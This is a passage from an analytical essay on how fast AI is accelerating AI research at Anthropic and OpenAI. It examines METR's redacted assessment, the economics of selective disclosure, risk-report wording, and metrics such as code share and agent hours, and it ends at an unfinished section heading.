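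Growing overestimates would make outsiders underrate the improvement in methods, but it is less clear that the overestimates have grown. In early 2025, Anthropic was already correcting guesses that were too high. Willison (2025) posted a correction from a writer who had heard from the company. Anthropic had told the writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

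If an outsider overestimates the computation for two models by the same factor, the estimated growth between them is unaffected. Vladimir Nesov's revisions after the December disclosure are an example. Nesov posted them on LessWrong in reply to *backslashN's Shortform*, where backslashN (2026) called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now guessed about a quarter of that. Half of the reduction came from assuming fewer chips and half from assuming that they did slower, more precise arithmetic. Nesov also cut a guess for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027 by a factor of four, from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷, so the estimated growth between the two models is still about twentyfold.

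The overestimates might plausibly grow over time. Outsiders often estimate the final training run by assuming that it uses some fraction of a company's total supply of chips. Kaplan says a great deal of computation goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If the share used outside the final run is rising and outsiders keep assuming the old one, their estimates will be further off each year. Nobody outside the company has the figures to check this. Nesov also points out that a claim about "most" of the Claude models is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the largest, having exceeded 10²⁶.

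### Fast companies that say nothing

Outsiders learn about speedups partly from what companies choose to disclose. Suppose five developers have sped up by factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and those above 1.6 keep their figures private. The three disclosed figures average 1.3, while the average for all five is 1.68.

This misleads only someone who forgets about the two silent developers. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that others should often be able to infer what a silent person is hiding. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is, can prove it for free, and can't get away with lying. If buyers know all this, they will assume the worst about a seller who proves nothing.

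The same argument also applies to developers that want to look slow, perhaps to avoid regulation. Suppose outsiders know the five figures but not which developer has which. If nobody discloses anything, outsiders will assume the average, 1.68, for each. The developers at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 can look slower by proving their figures, so they do. Outsiders can now work out that the remaining two average 2.25, which gives the developer at 2.0 a reason to prove its figure too. Outsiders then know that the fastest developer's speedup is 2.5, although it has disclosed nothing.

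Real companies keep a great deal private, so at least one of the assumptions must fail. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that proof is free. Disclosure can help competitors, and a firm will accept that harm only if it gains enough from changing outsiders' minds. Suppose that proving a speedup harms a developer as much as appearing 0.4 faster would. The developer at 2.0 stays silent, because looking like 2.25 is better than disclosing and being as badly off as if it looked like 2.4. The developer at 1.5 still discloses, because the equivalent of looking like 1.9 is better than looking like 2.25. The three slower developers therefore disclose and the two faster ones don't, as in the original example.

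Faster developers probably have more to lose by proving their speedup, which makes this pattern more likely. By the lead-time formula, a method that doubles the pace of research gives five times the lead of one that raises it by 20%, if both stay secret equally long. The faster developer therefore risks a much larger lead if proving the speedup means revealing the method to rivals.

In 1985 Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, dropped a different assumption, that outsiders know whether a silent firm has anything to report. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having measured its own speedup, regardless of how large it is, and proof is free again. Developers that measured 2.0 or 2.5 stay silent, and so do all those that didn't measure their speedup. Outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, so their best estimate for any silent developer is about 1.84. The fastest developer therefore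 looks much slower than it is, and it can stay silent indefinitely without being identified.

Dye's condition fits AI quite well, because research speedup is hard to measure even from inside a company. METR reports that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking basic indicators of how far they have automated their research, including how researchers spend their time and how computation is allocated. Some companies may not know their own figure. Anthropic has less excuse than most for not knowing, because it has monitored internally for signs that its research was accelerating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the company's February 2026 risk report, mentions a confidential supplement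 with results from that monitoring.

Under both Verrecchia's and Dye's arguments, outsiders are still right on average. In the example with costly proof, outsiders who assign 2.25 to both silent developers can't tell the two apart, but they still get the correct overall average of 1.68. The public estimate is too low only if people take the visible figures as typical.

People tend to be too trusting when someone withholds information. In laboratory experiments that the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player knew a secret number and could either reveal it or stay silent, and earned more if the other player guessed high. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The public rarely gets such feedback about a company's research speedup.

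Selective silence has the opposite effect when a company benefits from being thought fast, for instance because it is raising money. If the same five developers, with the same cost of 0.4, each want to look as fast as possible, the developers at 2.0 and 2.5 disclose. The other three stay silent because none would gain enough to cover the cost. The visible average is then 2.25, well above the true average of 1.68, and a careless reader overestimates the pace of the industry.

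Anthropic's disclosure about training computation could fit either motive. It showed that the company's methods were better than outsiders had assumed, and McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. A company with inefficient training would have had less reason to volunteer the number. But Anthropic also argued for a lower threshold that would bring more of its own models under regulation, which would not obviously impress investors.

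### When the best evidence stays private

A developer may let an outside evaluator publish a conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Readers who don't fully trust the evaluator then have to rely on whatever other evidence is public.

Suppose a reader thinks that a developer's speedup is either 1.2 or 2, and gives the higher figure a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

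new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the higher figure is true

The published evidence, say a few benchmark scores, is twice as likely if the speedup is 2, which raises the odds of that speedup to 1 to 2. The evidence that the company removed, say training curves from before and after a change in method, is ten times as likely if the speedup is 2. A reader who could see all the evidence would arrive at odds of 5 to 1. A reader who sees only the evaluator's conclusion might consider that conclusion four times as likely if the speedup is 2, allowing for the chance that the evaluator is wrong.

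| What the reader sees | Chance that the speedup is 2 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 1.36 |
| The published evidence | 33% | 1.47 |
| The evaluator's conclusion | 50% | 1.60 |
| All the evidence | 83% | 1.87 |

A cautious reader of the published evidence barely changes their estimate, which is reasonable. The evaluator and the reader may both be careful and agree about how to interpret evidence, yet still reach very different estimates.

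The gap shrinks as readers trust the evaluator more, and it closes when they trust the evaluator fully, because they can then update on the conclusion as much as they would on the evidence. The gap is also smaller if the private evidence is weaker than it sounds. Training curves with several plausible explanations might be only three times as likely under the higher figure, rather than ten times, and the fully informed reader would then reach 60% instead of 83%.

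The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was less precise about the speedup from AI than the private one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. Anthropic's public statement isn't false, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

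Other developers have kept similar control over what becomes public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their full reasoning traces, along with private information about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

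When public evidence is weak, readers stay close to their earlier estimates, which aren't always too low. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains of Mythos Preview to human research but couldn't publish the interviews supporting this reassuring claim. If Anthropic was right, a reader who already suspected that AI had caused the gains would have gone on overestimating AI's part in them. This kind of secrecy keeps the public estimate too low only when progress has sped up and most people haven't noticed yet.

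### Can readers correct for the secrecy?

Mowshowitz argues, roughly, that everybody knows AI companies keep secrets, so a sensible reader could adjust for them. Employees with inside information had been warning loudly that progress was very fast, and people could have used those reactions to infer what the hidden evidence was like. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's finding of a doubled pace surprised anyone, and thinks that people who changed their minds a lot because of it had made a mistake earlier.

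Readers can certainly correct the direction of the error. The size is harder, because they need to know the very things that companies keep private. Suppose released models show a speedup of 1.5 a year after the pace changed. Turning the release-delay formula around gives

true speedup = 1 + (visible speedup − 1) / (1 − d/T)

The true speedup is 1.67 if the delay is three months, 2 if it is six months, and 3 if it is nine. A reader who doesn't know the delay can say that the true speedup is above 1.5, and perhaps name a sensible middle value, but the range of possible values is still wide. A policymaker might treat a company improving 1.67 times as fast very differently from one improving three times as fast. The reader also has to know when the pace changed, which is easier to tell from inside the company.

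Sometimes it is unclear even whether the public estimate is too low or too high. Anthropic was using less computation than outsiders thought, though it would have been natural to assume that, like any secretive company, it was using more than it disclosed. When companies are selectively silent, a quiet one may be hiding a large speedup, in which case the reader should correct the estimate upward, or it may have nothing impressive to show, in which case the correction should be downward.

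Experts who try to work backwards from published numbers reach different estimates. Kwa concluded from Anthropic's code output that coding agents had more than doubled what its researchers get done, though some of Kwa's METR colleagues dispute the analysis. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. The two estimates concern different quantities and dates, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but a reader correcting for secrecy could use them to support very different adjustments.

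Not every low estimate results from secrecy. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in the public system card for Claude Opus 5.5. People who still believed in a much smaller speedup after that had either missed the number or doubted it. Some doubt was reasonable, since a company's claim about its own speed is weaker evidence when outsiders can't check it.

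## What an evaluator found inside Anthropic, and what it could not publish

METR's November assessment is the best available test of how much AI companies keep secret. METR's evaluators saw some of what Anthropic knew about the pace of its own research, and readers can compare their conclusions with what Anthropic had already told the public.

### Eleven weeks of access

Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to a news site's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The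 team studied benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and how much staff used AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists employee surveys.

The evaluators worked only from records and interviews. As Brinsa notes, they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They therefore couldn't check Anthropic's scores by running their own tests. Anthropic gave them more than they expected, but it could decline individual requests. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split. The check would probably have shown more about Anthropic's priorities than about its pace.

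METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. If that worry had any effect, it probably made the published criticism milder. The team doesn't seem to have set out to find a dramatic result, since Mowshowitz writes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

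### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method behind the index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the score approaches 100% as capability rises further above difficulty. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores at once. This puts two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models' scores link those tests.

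METR compared the rate at which AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The newer slope was 1.9 times as steep, so Anthropic had made almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR's baseline was 19 months long, but Chan and Huamani loosely describe it as the pace of a year earlier, and Cotra as the pace of the previous twelve months.

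The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed shape of the curve. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR couldn't use the fit to choose between them.

An invented example shows how the same scores can imply either a speedup or a slowdown, depending on this assumption. Suppose a developer finishes one model a year, and three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same benchmark. With *a* set to 1, the formula above gives capability gains of 1.10 in the first year and 1.85 in the second, a speedup of about 1.7. If the analyst assumes instead that task difficulty follows a bell curve, the gains are 0.67 and 0.97, a speedup of about 1.4. If the tasks are assumed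 to be spread evenly from easy to hard, the gains are 25 and 20 percentage points, which means progress has slowed.

The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores. Under the formula, a rise from 97% to 98% counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. On a test of 100 questions, rising from 97% to 98% takes only one more correct answer, and one mistake in the answer key could hide it. METR listed the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the limitations of its analysis.

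METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers, and the estimate fell to 1.4. It offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' inflated scores would make the benchmarks look easier than they are, and Anthropic's newer models would get too little credit for doing well on them. The second explanation is most plausible if the competitors' tuning has increased since 2025, because a constant bias would affect old and new models in much the same way.

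The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters for judging secrecy because an outsider could underestimate the speedup through the choice of comparison alone. Public indexes normally combine many developers, so an outsider who used one might have found a smaller speedup than METR did, even with all of Anthropic's scores.

The headline estimate of about 2 draws on AECI and other evidence, including the evidence METR couldn't publish. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz's summary gives those numbers as a confidence interval, but they reflect the evaluators' judgement rather than a statistical calculation. Brinsa reports that most of the evaluators, but not all, thought a doubling likely.

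The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and a result someone can grade, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. Deciding which experiment to try next is much harder to grade, and METR was unsure how far the gains extend to such work.

### A slow baseline

Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a time before late 2025, so using that period as the baseline may exaggerate the speedup. Suppose its normal pace was 18 points a year on some index, but it gained only 15 a year during the baseline period. A later pace of 28.5 would be 1.9 times the baseline but less than 1.6 times the normal pace.

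Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone forecasting from the old trend needs to know how much steeper the line has become, whatever made it flat before, while working out how much AI has changed research requires knowing whether the earlier period was typical.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline than METR does. As Cotra explains, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires capabilities to improve, or Anthropic to expect them to improve, at twice the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI. METR's figure of 1.9 uses the average rate over 19 months, so it might be lower by the policy's measure. Anthropic told investors in a filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra concluded that it had already crossed it.

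### What the unreleased models added

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models. METR's estimate was about 1.9, and Mowshowitz attributes the increase to the addition of newer internal models. Other things also changed between the two estimates, so the difference doesn't directly measure how much outsiders miss by seeing only released models. Different organizations made the estimates, and METR's came later, so it covers more of the faster period. The benchmarks, the baseline and the dates assigned to each model may also have differed. METR's choices about the distribution of difficulty alone moved its estimate by much more than 0.2, and 1.7 lies well inside the 95% interval around 1.9.

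A two-month release delay would also produce a difference of about this size. METR could correct for such a delay by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, which Brinsa singles out as an especially useful date. That would put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The internal models were more useful for judging whether progress had jumped once, at Mythos, or sped up for good. If the old trend would have added 12 points in a year, a one-time jump of 12 points and a doubling of the pace both produce a 24-point gain that year. The next year's gain would be 12 points after a one-time jump, but 24 if the pace had doubled for good. Newer models are the best way to tell which explanation is right, and METR found that the unreleased ones made a lasting change more plausible.

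The scores that Anthropic published in December, after METR had finished, fit that conclusion. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November. Even over a full four months, that is about 2.6 points a month, compared with about 1.3 before Opus 4.5. The series is short, and the comparison is valid only if Anthropic has not rescaled the index since April, but the old pace had clearly not returned by November.

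### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion, because they were guessing at how much computation Anthropic used, while METR had the company's own records.

They were much less sure what did cause the acceleration. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%. That number is a subjective estimate, and METR described the uncertainty as substantial.

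The 80% is AI's share of the *increase* in pace. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, the increase equals the old pace and AI supplies 80% of it, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That factor would be 1.24 if the total speedup were 1.3, and 2.6 if the total were 3. If AI supplied just over half of a doubling, say 55%, the factor would be 1.55. Readers who quote "twice as fast because of AI" are therefore claiming somewhat more than METR did.

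Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup to credit to AI, and the interviews show why the share is hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that staff had once left some experiments undone because coding a single idea could take a day or two, and that with AI they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Both could be right about their own part of the company. AI may also increase the benefit of hiring, since a new employee with a capable coding agent can become useful sooner.

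AI mostly contributed by helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### Why twelve times faster doesn't mean twelve times the progress

Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much AI was helping them in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. In October, respondents said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Voting was voluntary, and respondents could not observe how long the same month's work would have taken without AI.

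Even an accurate answer would not measure how much research had sped up. Suppose a researcher used to try the two best ideas each week and now tries 24. Trying 24 by hand would have taken twelve weeks, so "twelve times faster" is accurate. But the researcher would previously have skipped 22 of those ideas. If each of them is worth a tenth as much as one of the best two, the value of a week's work rises from 2 to 4.2, slightly more than double.

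Applying the steps that Kwa used for Anthropic's code output reduces this figure too. With the same exponents, 12 times as much labour gives about 3.9 times the research output. If half of all progress comes from algorithms, models improve about 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for discoveries getting harder would lower this further, perhaps close to METR's estimate of 2.

The agreement is weaker support for METR's estimate than it looks. If staff overestimated their gain by a factor of two, the same calculation still gives an overall speedup of about 1.8. Because it turns a wide range of answers into similar results, a poll can't do much to narrow the estimate.

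### What METR had to leave out

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. It was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they occurred in the text. According to METR, these descriptions cover every redaction that was important for its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are:

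| Subject | What METR published | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Estimates from AECI, with their ranges | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's share | A majority, perhaps 80% | Much of the reasoning, and separate figures for each stage of training |
| Limits to further acceleration | No obvious bottleneck in the next year | Details of the bottlenecks METR considered |
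| Future models | The fact that METR had seen forecasts | The forecasts |

Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy as its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on X. In posts that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

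Anthropic later gave the same defence in a letter declining a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the loss of verification was a trade-off the company continues to assess.

The defence is plausible for much of what is missing. From details of bottlenecks, a competitor could learn which problems are worth solving next, and perhaps where Anthropic is weak. An estimate of algorithmic progress broken down by stage could show rivals where the largest gains are. A single figure for the whole company would be less useful to them. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have published more such figures while withholding the details, because they don't know what form the evidence took.

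Anthropic has since published some similar information. A month after METR's report, it released its record of pretraining loss and AECI scores for three unreleased models. METR had also examined pretraining metrics, though possibly not the same ones. By December, then, the company thought outsiders could see at least some of its internal measurements without too much harm.

METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions but did not endorse it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They must rely on it most for the finding that there is no obvious bottleneck. That finding is central to forecasts of further acceleration, but readers can't see which bottlenecks METR looked for or how it ruled them out.

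Publishing everything might not have settled these questions, because much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. For example, if Anthropic needed half as much computation as before to reach a given result, the improvement might have come from AI, from new employees, or from a project that researchers had begun a year earlier. If the evidence had been public, more readers could have proposed and tested such explanations, and they might have become more or less sure that AI caused the acceleration.

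### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic had already described its pace in its August 2026 Risk Report, a long document about the dangers of its models. It published the report on 14 August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives 15 July as the cut-off date for the information in Anthropic's report.

The public version disclosed some things that companies usually keep quiet. Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported. Anthropic also said that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found the company noticeably less confident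 in this rating than before, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests.

Anthropic was less open about the size of the speedup. Publicly, it described a significant gain from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It argued that calling the gain about 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

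The criticism is fair, because a reader who took the public wording to mean anything from 1.2 to 2 would have settled on about 1.6. The press could not be more precise. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published the same day, repeated that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

The public sentence may have been correct even if the true total was slightly above 2, because it was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's November estimate was about how fast the models improve for any reason. If the total acceleration was 1.97 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution was a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic could then have said "not yet by a factor of 2" with some confidence, but it said privately that the factor might exceed 2, which shows that it was not very confident.

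Competitive secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving that statement out of the public version, because the statement gives rivals no method to copy. The indicator behind the estimate may well have been sensitive, but Anthropic could have published its uncertainty without the indicator. News that a competitor had nearly doubled its pace might encourage others to invest more in AI research tools, but they had already heard that Anthropic was significantly faster. Anthropic's safety policy also used the number 2 as a threshold, so the company had a reason unrelated to copying to be careful about that number. Outsiders can't tell whether that reason influenced the wording.

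METR reviewed the August report while making its own assessment. Nobody had required an outside review, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request one, had not. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but disagreed about how close those models had come to the early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had to wait almost twelve weeks, until 5 November, to learn that the private version expressed less certainty. In that time, a developer working at double speed would make progress that used to take more than five months.

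### The earlier review, where private evidence was reassuring

METR had reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in the spring, with a different result. Anthropic had argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Models had by then saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

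METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic had also told respondents that it would use the survey to help rule out a higher risk level, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

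Five of the 16 initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify their answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

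METR also found that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation of research, though AI could speed research up dramatically long before that. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might accelerate enormously. By November, METR was reporting this general kind of acceleration, with AI helping people but doing little of the most important work by itself.

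All the flaws in the survey were likely to make AI look less capable than it was, but they came from careless design and had little to do with competitive secrecy. METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

The private evidence, by contrast, gave METR meaningful reason to think the risk was lower. Anthropic shared analyses of how staff used the model, results from the capability index and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made. This evidence wasn't enough on its own, and METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. In the spring, someone who had read only the public report would have had good reason to be more worried than METR was, but by autumn such a reader had reason to be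 less worried.

In the spring, METR advised Anthropic to look beyond surveys and track algorithmic efficiency over time, or spending on the various inputs to research. In the autumn, Anthropic showed METR estimates of algorithmic progress but removed them from the published report. The terms of publication had improved by then, since Anthropic had a general right to veto the spring review but could only redact the autumn one. Anthropic redacted nothing in the spring, when METR was mostly criticising a survey, and made its redactions once METR had better evidence about the pace of progress.

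### How far off was the public?

If METR's central estimate of a speedup of 2 is right, Anthropic's published figures were too low. The Haiku system card gave 1.7, which accounts for 70% of the increase in pace. The Opus 5.5 card gave 1.5 or more, which accounts for half of the increase if 1.5 is taken as the best estimate. The error would be much larger if the true speedup is closer to 3. If it is 1.4, as METR found when it included all developers' models, both published figures were too high.

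The redactions seem to have hidden little about the pace. METR's published analysis of AECI gives 1.9, and the team's judgement after seeing everything was about 2. The hidden evidence may have made the evaluators more confident that the true figure wasn't 1.1, which is valuable, but it hardly moved their central estimate. METR's report also revealed the previously secret scores of the newer unreleased models, which were some of the evidence that mattered most for that estimate.

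The redactions hid much more about the cause of the speedup than about its size. Readers who don't trust METR can use the AECI results to judge for themselves how fast Anthropic is moving. But the only support they can see for the claim that AI now causes most of the acceleration is a few interview quotations, a loose poll and METR's assurance. That claim also matters most for forecasts. If hiring caused most of the speedup, progress should slow when hiring does, but if AI caused it, each better model may speed up work on the next.

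Anthropic is only one company, and it invited the evaluators in, so its case can't show how large the gap is at a developer that refuses such access, or even whether the public estimate there is too low. But the case does show that a developer can publish a true upper limit, "not yet by a factor of 2", when its own best estimate is almost exactly at that limit.

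## What developers do reveal, and which way the balance tips

Developers hide their methods but advertise how much AI helps their researchers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures that suggest a far larger speedup than METR's estimate of a doubled research pace. Anyone who took those figures at face value would have overestimated the speedup, regardless of what the companies withheld.

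### Counting code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was a few per cent. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put it above 90% by November. The share depends on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders were already quoting 90% or more at the time of the May figure because they included scripts and experimental code.

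The share of code Claude writes doesn't show how much faster anyone works. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude takes over 90 of those lines, its share is 90% and the team's output hasn't changed, though people have more time for other things. If the team keeps writing 100 lines and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is also 90%, but output is ten times as large.

Anthropic's engineers each merge eight times as much code as before, so output did grow, but the company calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. If Claude writes 80% of the merged code, the other 20% is still 1.6 times an engineer's entire former output. People who now mostly direct Claude are unlikely to have written that much themselves. Anthropic explains that this 20% includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's work that its tracking misses.

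Some of the new code also has little value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic gained some cleaner software rather than four years of research.

Competitors can learn very little from these figures, because Claude Code is sold publicly and they can find out for themselves how much code it writes.

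### Counting agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that in mid-August the agents in its research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the time people worked. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio had risen to 5.7 by November.

The press soon treated agents' running time as a measure of work done. Fortune's summary of its story on the post, Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described agents as doing three days' work for each day a human researcher does. But an agent can accomplish more in eight hours than a person does, or much less. Anthropic describes Claude spending about two hours tracing a crash that would normally have taken two to three days. Other agents spend their hours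 on failed attempts or duplicate another agent's work.

One large project can also change the ratio a great deal. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. For a hypothetical research organisation with 2,000 people working 20 days a month, a run of that size would add 2.75 to the month's ratio without improving any AI model.

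OpenAI has published less flattering numbers too. In the September post, it reported that a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what agents wrote. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises the November results, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of agent use.

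These figures are more useful to a competitor than Anthropic's code counts because they could help it decide how much computing power to give its own staff. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by usage was using more than $600 of agent computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November, according to Udinmwen, top researchers were using up to $23,000.

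Even percentages can reveal how a company allocates its chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs that its reinforcement-learning workloads devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number devoted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. If *A* is the number of GPUs that Astra-class models had before the restriction and *B* the number that other models had, then

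0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. A competitor can therefore work out that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads.

### How much of the work AI leads

In September Anthropic tried to measure its own AI research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computation. To measure the first, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

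IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

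The method could easily overstate AI's role. Claude was judging its own contribution, and the sample can't include work that leaves no written record, such as thinking or talking over lunch. People probably do most of that work.

The 26% doesn't translate directly into a speedup either. If the AI-led work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower because AI-led work still takes time. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% itself, because it shows how quickly the company is coming to trust AI with whole tasks.

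### Asking the staff

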